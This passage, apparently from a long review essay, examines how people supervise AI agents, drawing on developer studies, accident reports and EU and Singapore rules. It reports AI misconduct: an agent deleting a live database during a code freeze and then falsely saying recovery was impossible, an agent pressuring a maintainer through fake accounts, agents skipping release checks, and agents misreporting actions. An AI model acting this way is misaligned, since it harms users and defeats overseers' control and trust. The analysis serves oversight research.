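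The numerical check could not catch this because a shortcut can produce the correct average. Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 millimetres per second. The average is 5, and an agent that looks only at the middle fly also gets 5. Its result doesn't show how differently the flies responded, and the same shortcut would probably give a wrong answer on another group of flies.

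Misaligned data can be even harder to notice. In another task, the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging. It had to calculate the leg's speed, smooth out the noise, apply a threshold, and match the labels to a separate record of when the fly was walking. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs, and the graph looks plausible. If a leg swings for 5 frames and then stays planted for 10, the shift puts the wrong label on 2 frames in every 15.

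The project's lead researcher checked such analyses by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. But the legs still appear to alternate after a one-frame shift, so a reviewer also has to compare the labels with the frames. The researcher said this kind of error sometimes occurs, and Passi and Singh do not trace it to a particular run.

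The team also disagreed about what a correct result proved. Some of its prompts gave the agent only the goal, the data and the desired output, while others added intermediate steps and ready-made functions for handling the data. The project's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, so the team would be partly responsible for its success. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but cost more to run. An agent that succeeds with detailed expert instructions may still fail when a colleague makes a one-line request for the same analysis.

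This team had time to reconstruct runs, knew what the answers should be, and was looking for failures. Most supervisors have none of these advantages. The cases come from a single laboratory, so they show that such errors can pass a check on the output, but not how common the errors are.

### More effort before the run

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The developers then drew diagrams of how they worked. The researchers compared the diagrams with an older theory by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

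Operators of earlier machines had to turn their plan into commands, but a coding agent can follow a plan written in ordinary language, so most of the initial teaching now happens during planning. Park and colleagues also added a stage for waiting, because developers often left the agent alone while they planned another task or watched YouTube. Developers sometimes wrote what they learned from a task into files that would guide the agent next time.

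The researchers then studied 102 Reddit discussions containing nearly 13,000 comments. Developers described planning more carefully so that they would have less to watch and correct later. Some had an agent question them about missing details, or had two models criticise each other's plans. In the first 30 discussions, the researchers marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Of these, 39% were about planning and reusable instructions, 33% about reviewing finished work, and 7% about watching the agent. These figures reflect what people wrote about, which may differ from how they spent their time.

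Reusable instructions save developers from repeating corrections. One developer kept a file where the agent recorded its mistakes. But an agent may follow written guidance less closely as the conversation grows, so some developers used hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. One hook ran the relevant test after every edit and returned any failure to the agent.

Developers also used other agents for some of the review. A few kept certain work for themselves to preserve their understanding, which is consistent with Bainbridge's account of how skills fade. One periodically rewrote a risky function by hand.

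Park and colleagues did not test whether more planning led to fewer errors. They also selected the discussions with the most passages about supervision, which probably favoured people with elaborate routines. If developers check less of the result because they planned carefully, they will lose some of the benefit of planning.

### When developers step in

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half used agents daily, and 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

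This seems to conflict with the interviews from a year earlier, in which developers rarely watched. By 2026, agents were doing longer tasks, which gave people more to watch. The survey answer is also broad enough that someone who glances at the screen between emails could truthfully choose it. Several of Park's participants alternated between reading the agent's output and doing something else.

Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only about a third had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky command or modify a file it should not touch. These situations may be less common, or developers may be less likely to notice them in time.

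When asked where they wanted the agent to check in, 65% of respondents chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) found a similar preference for selective check-ins among 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted check-ins at important milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

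Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully did not reliably review its actions carefully. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any sign in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

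Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, but the survey did not ask whether the actions were familiar or harmless.

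How much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. In a company that lets each developer choose the settings, one may supervise a database change closely while a colleague lets the agent make a similar change on its own.

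### Failures that users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at what goes wrong from the user's point of view. They define a delegation failure as an agent carrying out a task in a way that departs from what the user expected. An agent that simply cannot solve a coding problem does not count. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

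| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Takes a consequential action without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
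| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Marks a support request as resolved too early |

The shares are approximate. In a check against human judgements, the model was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

In 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from the expected course of action. In some of these cases, a user approved a plan and the agent then did something else, which is a problem for anyone who reviews the plan instead of the work.

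In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, a growing share of complaints were about agents breaking instructions. On Reddit, Mittal and colleagues found that the share of failures that involved departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share that involved wasted time and resources rose. These trends could both be real, because the studies counted different things. Tang and colleagues included faulty code, so a fall in faulty code would raise the share of every other type of complaint. Mittal and colleagues left out faulty code but counted wasted resources, which matter more as people give agents longer tasks. People may also be more likely to complain to the agent about ignored instructions and to other users about high bills.

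### What people do not remember or notice

Mittal and colleagues also tested how well people remember such failures. They asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had not met their expectations, and only 36 described a specific delegation failure. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios from five categories and said whether they had experienced something similar. Every category had at least one person who reported experiencing it. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about an excessively flattering or apologetic agent recognised the experience, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

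How often people recognised a failure had almost no correlation with how often they recalled it (rank correlation −0.06) or with the number of Reddit reports about it (0.03). Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the rankings are rough, but open interview questions and counts of online complaints are poor ways to find out which failures are common.

Prompting people with examples helps only if they noticed the failure when it happened. Participants rated more serious categories as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced an agent bypassing a security control. This may not have happened to the other 12, or it may have happened without them ever finding out.

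The most common long-term remedy that participants proposed for failures was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of proposals. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one more often suggested better instructions or manual checks. One user had learned not to rely on the agent's summary and had started reviewing every change before saving it.

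In self-reports, people may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, or misremember what they checked. Mosier's pilots, for example, recalled warning signs that had not been there. Watching people work avoids some of these errors, but Park's participants were thinking aloud in front of researchers, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Online surveys also attract careless and fake answers. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded 380, most of them because the respondent finished suspiciously fast.

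### Supervising several agents

Many developers start another agent while they wait for the first. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly did this. Running three sessions at once was most common. One participant said that running five or six meant almost constantly answering questions or redirecting agents, which felt like coding full time again.

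People who supervise several agents at once run short of attention. Participants returned to a session and found the agent stuck on an unanswered question. One had forgotten what they had asked the first agent to do by the time they got back to it. To cope, participants gave agents tasks that involved different files, kept written logs, and arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. When tasks overlapped, one participant found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

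The time it takes to switch between agents reduces how many a person can keep busy. Suppose each agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. Each agent takes up 3 of every 13 minutes of the supervisor's time, so one person can keep about four going. If the supervisor also needs 2 minutes to remember what the agent was doing, each agent takes up 5 of every 15 minutes, and the limit drops to three. At that limit, the supervisor spends all their time responding to agents that have stopped and has none left to watch the ones that are running.

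Long and colleagues built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

Supervising several agents may also be tiring. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had felt mental fatigue from using or overseeing it too much. The risk was highest among people who used several tools or oversaw several agents. These people may have had more demanding jobs, so the survey does not establish that the agents caused the fatigue.

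### Work that employers do not see

Developers who supervise agents spend time planning, maintaining instructions, answering the agent's questions and rereading its corrections, and the finished code does not show how much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of all respondents reported both, so an employer who asked only about workload would not learn how demanding developers find supervision.

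Developers may not be doing some of the checking that their employers assume they do. Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Nearly half worried that others would hold them responsible for such code.

Performance measures can make this worse. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article on the same survey of US workers as saying that some firms reward employees for how much AI they use. Meta, for example, counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. A developer who spends a morning finding a serious error and discards the code would score lower on that measure than one who accepts the code unread. Wu and colleagues recommend that managers count supervision as work and allow time for it. Passi and Singh warn against adding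 it informally to an already full workload.

### How far the findings apply beyond programming

Programmers have unusually good tools for supervising an agent. They can run tests, see which lines changed, and often restore an earlier version. They also tend to understand the software they use. Someone whose agent pays invoices has no automatic test for whether a dinner was a business expense, and cannot easily take back a payment. But an accountant may find a receipt easier to check than a programmer finds a thousand lines of unfamiliar code.

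The studies include few people whose experience could show which difference matters more. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about using agents for research, writing and administration but found them small and mostly inactive. Of the 73 users they surveyed, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, though more than half also used agents for administrative tasks.

The survey of US workers covered more occupations. According to the technology news site ITPro, 26% of people in marketing and 19% in human resources reported the fatigue, compared with 18% in software development. The fatigue extends beyond programming, but the survey measured only how people felt, so it doesn't show how they checked an agent's work or what they missed.

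## Accidents, incidents and legal responsibility

Accident investigators use equipment logs, recordings and testimony to trace a single failure of supervision from beginning to end, which interviews and surveys seldom do. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published two unusually detailed accounts of accidents in which people were supposed to be monitoring an automated system.

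### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to an antenna cable that came loose 52 minutes into the voyage.

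Without the antenna, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate ignored wind and current, which pushed the ship west by about half a mile an hour. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. The map on the console therefore kept showing the ship on its planned route.

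The crew had several checks, but most relied on the same faulty data. Officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using the GPS receiver's figures. An alarm compared the receiver's position with one that the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and normally sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning with the same speed and heading data, the two positions matched and the alarm could not detect the error.

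A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, would have revealed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, it would have been about 14 miles off course by then. The NTSB found no sign that the second receiver was faulty and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the positions. The chief officer may have misremembered, as Mosier's pilots did.

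In the last four hours, the officers explained away or ignored one piece of evidence after another:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare stopped him from identifying it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away from the right one.
- After 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket. The second officer, now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
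- The captain asked the second officer whether he had seen the next buoy. He said yes, although he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on course and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy.
- Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer again took no action, and the ship grounded at 22:25.

A depth alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes earlier. The crew normally set it to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting they used in port.

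Some of the conditions that contributed to the accident had existed for months. In February, the cruise line had moved the GPS antenna to reduce signal interruptions. Officers complained less afterwards, but people could trip over the new cable. Earlier interruptions had usually set off the position alarm, so officers took a silent alarm as proof that the GPS was working. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, in which people rely on a backup warning and stop reading the main indicator. The installer had also left the receiver's external alarm unconnected, and the officers had learned the system on the job, without a course or a test.

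The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's inaction. It suggested that three and a half years of reliable GPS had led them to believe they no longer needed a second source. It wrote that they were in effect "sailing the map display".

In Passi and Singh's terms, the officers had the means to intervene, since they could take the wheel at any time. They lacked knowledge of what the alarm could not detect, and the console gave them a poor view of the system's state. But bad design does not account for everything, because the second officer gave more weight to the map than to the lights and the missing buoy, which did not depend on the GPS.

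### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

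| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 s | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would probably have seen her |
| 1.2 s | The system determined that a collision was imminent and held back from braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
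| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

The system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It also could not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator was therefore most important when the system had failed to identify a hazard or predict its path.

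She could have seen the pedestrian, since nothing blocked the view and the street was lit. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. Video from inside the car shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

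Uber had removed other protections. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee had sat beside the driver to record unusual events. After a new tablet made the recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. When a British research organisation later recreated the crash on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

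The company had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, usually by checking after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and criticised Uber for having no effective measures against it. Investigators had a recording of where she looked and did not infer inattention from the collision, so the finding avoids the circular reasoning that Moray and Inagaki objected to. The evidence linking her distraction to automation is weaker, because she set up the phone at the start of the trip and the report does not compare her behaviour with how she drove an ordinary car. Some of the distraction might have occurred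 without any automation.

The case also shows that the four components lack a check on whether the overseer is doing her job. The operator was trained and had a clear view and a working brake pedal, but she was not looking. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

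### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. Although he had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was to make no further changes, it deleted the live database.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it himself. The Stack quotes Replit documentation stating that a rollback also covers database changes. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

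The main missing component was control. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and no software enforced it. An agent working on the development version of an app could also reach the live data, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said "should never be possible". Lemkin's knowledge was also incomplete, because he had to find out for himself that the data could be restored. SaaStr later advised companies to verify their recovery procedures without relying on the AI system for information about them.

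Masad announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's current documentation says that a published app gets its own production database. Separate databases would protect live data even if nobody were supervising the agent, but they do not enforce a freeze on everything else. SaaStr said that agents bypassing such freezes was still a large problem.

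### An agent that pressured a reviewer

The person who approves an action may also be the agent's target. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* reports that the attempt failed, and the institute says no harm resulted.

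Control was also missing in this incident. According to Anthropic's assessment, the test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so the agent could reach people who had no part in the test. The maintainer could refuse the change, which seems to have been enough this time, but could not see the agent's instructions or its trace. When several accounts support the same change, it can look as if several people have checked it. Two matching positions falsely reassured the officers on the Royal Majesty in the same way, because both came from the same data.

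The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Supervisors may therefore learn little about what an agent will do by asking about its principles before a task.

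Tony Garcia, a security chief whom TechTarget interviewed, expects ordinary organisations to have more trouble with overwhelmed reviewers than with manipulative agents. His own company's agents can produce dozens of code changes a day for people to approve. Garcia also suggests that companies may need to verify that an approval came from a person, for example with a physical security key, though this would not show whether that person had read the code.

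### What a case can establish

These cases show how one step led to the next, but not how often supervision fails. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 95 of every 100 dangerous actions, while reviewers at another stop only 5. Incident reports from both companies will describe only the dangerous actions that reviewers let through.

Investigators also look for causes after they know the outcome. Once a ship has run aground, a red light on the wrong side looks like an obvious warning. The NTSB guarded against hindsight in one instance. Two hours before the grounding, fishermen had radioed a cruise ship at a position that matched the Royal Majesty's. The NTSB judged it reasonable for the second officer not to respond, since he believed his ship was 17 miles away. It did not make the same allowance for how he interpreted the lights, although he was relying on the same mistaken belief. There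 are good reasons for the difference, because responding to lights is part of an officer's basic duty and the radio calls did not sound urgent. But someone who did not know the ship would run aground might have judged his actions differently.

Finding that a crew skipped a check does not show that skipping it was unusual. If officers on similar ships neglected the second receiver on nine voyages out of ten, the neglect was necessary for this accident but does not explain why this voyage ended differently from the others. Replaying an event helps explain such differences because it lets people change one condition and observe the result, as in the tests with a standard Volvo and the institute's repeated runs. A written account of a single event does not allow this.

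The quality of the evidence also varies widely. The NTSB had data logs, video and the power to investigate, while much of the public account of the Replit case comes from posts by Lemkin and Masad. NDTV reports that Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what happened. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page says that the agent "reportedly" deleted the database and lists five reports of the incident, but articles based on the same posts are not independent evidence.

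### Who absorbs the blame

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so courts and employers reach their own conclusions. Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers also disputed that she had been watching a show on her phone, saying that it was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another device.

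Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Passi and Singh apply it to people who use AI agents, whom they describe as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

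The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Uber's engineers and managers had made most of the decisions that left the operator as the last protection, and she alone faced criminal charges. But her control was not especially limited in the seconds before the crash. An attentive driver could probably have avoided it, and she was breaking a company rule she had been taught. One can think both that she deserved some punishment and that Uber escaped too lightly.

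One objection to the idea is that supervisors who face no consequences have less reason to check. A larger penalty might persuade the supervisor in the invoice example to check, but it can prevent harm only when checking would have revealed the problem. A supervisor who sees a split hotel receipt as two prompts that each comply with policy would approve it whatever the penalty. Judging responsibility fairly therefore requires asking what the supervisor could have found out with the time and information they had.

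Passi and Singh would divide responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. They recommend that deployers secure access to incident records, arrange independent reviews, and assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it. The Replit case shows that blame does not always fall on the user. Masad publicly called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. But Lemkin was a customer with a large audience, while the Tempe operator was an employee.

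### Laws that require supervision people may be unable to provide

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people cannot reliably perform the functions the policies give them. He argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto that person.

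Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies that want to use algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could proceed.

"Cannot" is arguably too strong. Reviewers stopped most unsafe actions with the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, and a safeguard that misses some is still useful if other safeguards back it up. But the testers Anthropic hired approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. This contrast supports Green's proposal better than his broadest claim, because it suggests that an organisation has to measure how well its own oversight works to know what protection it provides.

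Another reply is that a weak duty is better than none, because it gives regulators and injured people something to enforce. This is true only if the organisation would have used the system anyway, so that the duty adds a check. Green fears that organisations will instead use systems they would otherwise have avoided, because they can point to a human reviewer.

Green wrote about algorithms that inform government decisions on matters such as bail and benefits. Officials make those decisions one at a time, usually with a file they can read. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour, which makes a duty to supervise each one even harder to fulfil. But people overseeing an agent also have options that a bail judge does not, such as limiting in advance what the system can access or undoing what it did.

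### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They would usually cover an agent that ranks job candidates but not one that files expenses.

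Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Besides being able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system, overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits and detect when it is behaving abnormally. A console like the Royal Majesty's, which gave no sign that the system had lost its satellite data, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

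The article also names automation bias. It requires the provider to supply the system in a way that *enables* overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The duty therefore falls on the provider, although the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes the article slightly differently, as requiring overseers to stay alert to the bias. How well this works may depend on what the provider tells overseers. A general warning did not protect Skitka's students, but explaining both kinds of error in advance helped.

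For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters, given that Skitka's participants did no better in pairs than alone.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months. These duties address several of the failings in Tempe, where the company could monitor its operators but seldom did.

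Neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An employer could give a recruiter a well-designed screen, a training course and formal authority to overrule the system, then expect 300 decisions in a morning. A regulator could argue that this is not the "necessary support" the law requires, but would have no numerical limit to cite. The World Economic Forum raises a related objection: a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene, but it can't guarantee that they will still recognize when they should, because their skills fade as the system takes over the work.

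The dates on which these duties apply have been disputed. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

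### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the AI Act, it is voluntary and specific to agents, whether or not their use counts as high-risk. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help end users to act responsibly.

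On the first point, it goes further than Article 14 by recommending limits on the agent's tools, data access and autonomy. Limits of this type would have kept Replit's agent away from live data. On accountability, it recommends that organisations require human approval at chosen checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, rather than for every action.

Singapore's framework also warns about automation bias and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective. This recommendation is closer to Green's demand for evidence than anything in Articles 14 or 26. But Green wants the evidence before deployment and subject to public review, whereas an organisation that follows the framework audits itself and need not publish the results. Uber already had the cameras for such an audit in 2018, but a voluntary framework would not have required it to watch the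 recordings.

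## Specifying in advance what an agent may do and how

Singapore's framework recommends limiting agents in advance, but someone still has to decide the limits on scope and form for a particular task. *Scope* is what the agent may use or affect: which data, accounts and recipients, and how much money and time. *Form* is how it may work: which methods and kinds of action, in what order, and on what evidence.

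An agent can stay within its scope and still work in an unacceptable way. The agent that split the hotel receipt used the right account and a genuine receipt, and its two claims added up to the right amount, but its method was wrong. *SNARE* (2026) tests coding agents on harmless requests. In one task, four agents had to move an old database to a new structure, and all four exposed the live system's credentials. They could have used environment variables, which let a program use a password without displaying it. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check.

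Access rights can usually enforce limits on what an agent may do, because they determine what it can reach. Limits on how it may act are harder to enforce, because the same action may be acceptable or not depending on what came before it.

### A mandate for one office task

Suppose an employee wants an agent to file the receipts from a trip to Chicago. The company pays at most $200 a night for hotels, and one hotel receipt is for $260. A complete mandate might read:

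- *Goal:* File one expense claim for each receipt in the folder "Chicago, May", with the amount, date and vendor shown on the receipt.
- *Non-goals:* Don't try to get every claim accepted. Don't correct claims from earlier trips.
- *Resources:* Read that folder and the company's expense policy, and use my account in the expense system. Finish within an hour.
- *Permitted actions:* Read the policy first. Then draft all the claims, check each one against its receipt, and submit them.
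- *Prohibited outcomes:* One receipt appears in two claims, a receipt changes or disappears, or trip data leaves the company.
- *Spending limit:* Claim at most $300 for one receipt and $1,500 in total. Buy nothing.
- *Stop and ask:* Ask me if the system rejects a claim, if you can't read a figure, or if an expense might be personal. If I don't answer, leave the claim as a draft.
- *Required records:* For each claim, save the receipt's file name, the amount you read, the policy rule you applied and any rejection message.

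The first non-goal matters because an agent told only to file receipts may treat a rejection as an obstacle to get around. The prohibitions describe outcomes because an agent can usually reach an outcome in several ways, and the employee won't think of them all.

If this text is only part of the prompt, it relies on the agent to follow it, as Replit's agent failed to do with the code freeze. Software can enforce much of it:

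| Clause | What can enforce it | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A rule that every claim must have a receipt attached | Whether the agent read the receipt correctly |
| Non-goals | An account that cannot edit old claims | Whether the agent worded a claim misleadingly to get it accepted |
| Resources | Read-only access to the folder and policy, a sandbox that connects only to the expense system, and a timer | Whether the task needs anything else |
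| Permitted actions | A rule that blocks submission until the agent has opened the policy and drafted every claim | Whether the agent applied the policy correctly |
| Prohibited outcomes | Read-only access, the sandbox, and a rule that rejects a second claim for the same file | Whether two different files show the same receipt, which a classifier might catch |
| Spending limit | Limits in the expense system, and no access to payment tools | Almost nothing |
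| Stop and ask | Software that pauses the agent after any rejection | Whether a figure is unclear or an expense is personal |
| Required records | A rule that rejects claims with empty fields, and an automatic log of rejections | Whether the agent's entries are true |

With these limits in place, the system rejects the $260 hotel claim and the software pauses the agent. If the pause failed and the agent tried to split the claim into $200 for lodging and $60 for meals, the system would reject the second claim because it used the same receipt. Both safeguards work even if nobody notices that the two amounts look suspicious together.

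Few of the rules that people write for agents are backed by a control that enforces them. Developers often put rules for Claude Code in an instruction file that the model reads as ordinary text. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 such files and estimated that 4.4% of their security rules matched a control already built into Claude Code, if the control had to cover the whole rule, including its conditions. By looser standards, the estimate was 14 to 17%.

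A built-in control can enforce "do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. It cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because it does not inspect the contents of what the agent saves. It also cannot enforce a rule to publish a package only when making a release, because it can block publishing but cannot tell whether a release is under way. A developer cannot tell from how strongly a rule is worded whether a control exists to enforce it, and neither the file containing the rules nor the agent indicates this.

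Rules outside these percentages may still have been protected, because teams can write their own checks, as several rows of the table would require. Yan's search method also found only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files.

### Where an ambiguous clause breaks

The goal in the mandate covers "each receipt" in the folder, which may include receipts saved by a colleague on the same trip. The agent could claim the colleague's $42 taxi fare for the employee without breaking any of the enforced limits, because the receipt is in the right folder, the amount is small and the file appears in only one claim. Adding "paid with my company card ending 4412" to the goal would exclude the colleague's receipts.

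Agents often guess when an instruction leaves something open. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 versions of 69 technical tasks, varying how clearly each version stated the action, the target and the possible consequences. They counted acting on the wrong target separately from acting too broadly, such as running a sweeping command on the right target. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents made at least one of these errors in 56 to 68% of the runs in which they acted. They acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction left the target unclear, and they were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would do more damage. Most of the instructions were vague by design, so agents probably overstep less often in ordinary work.

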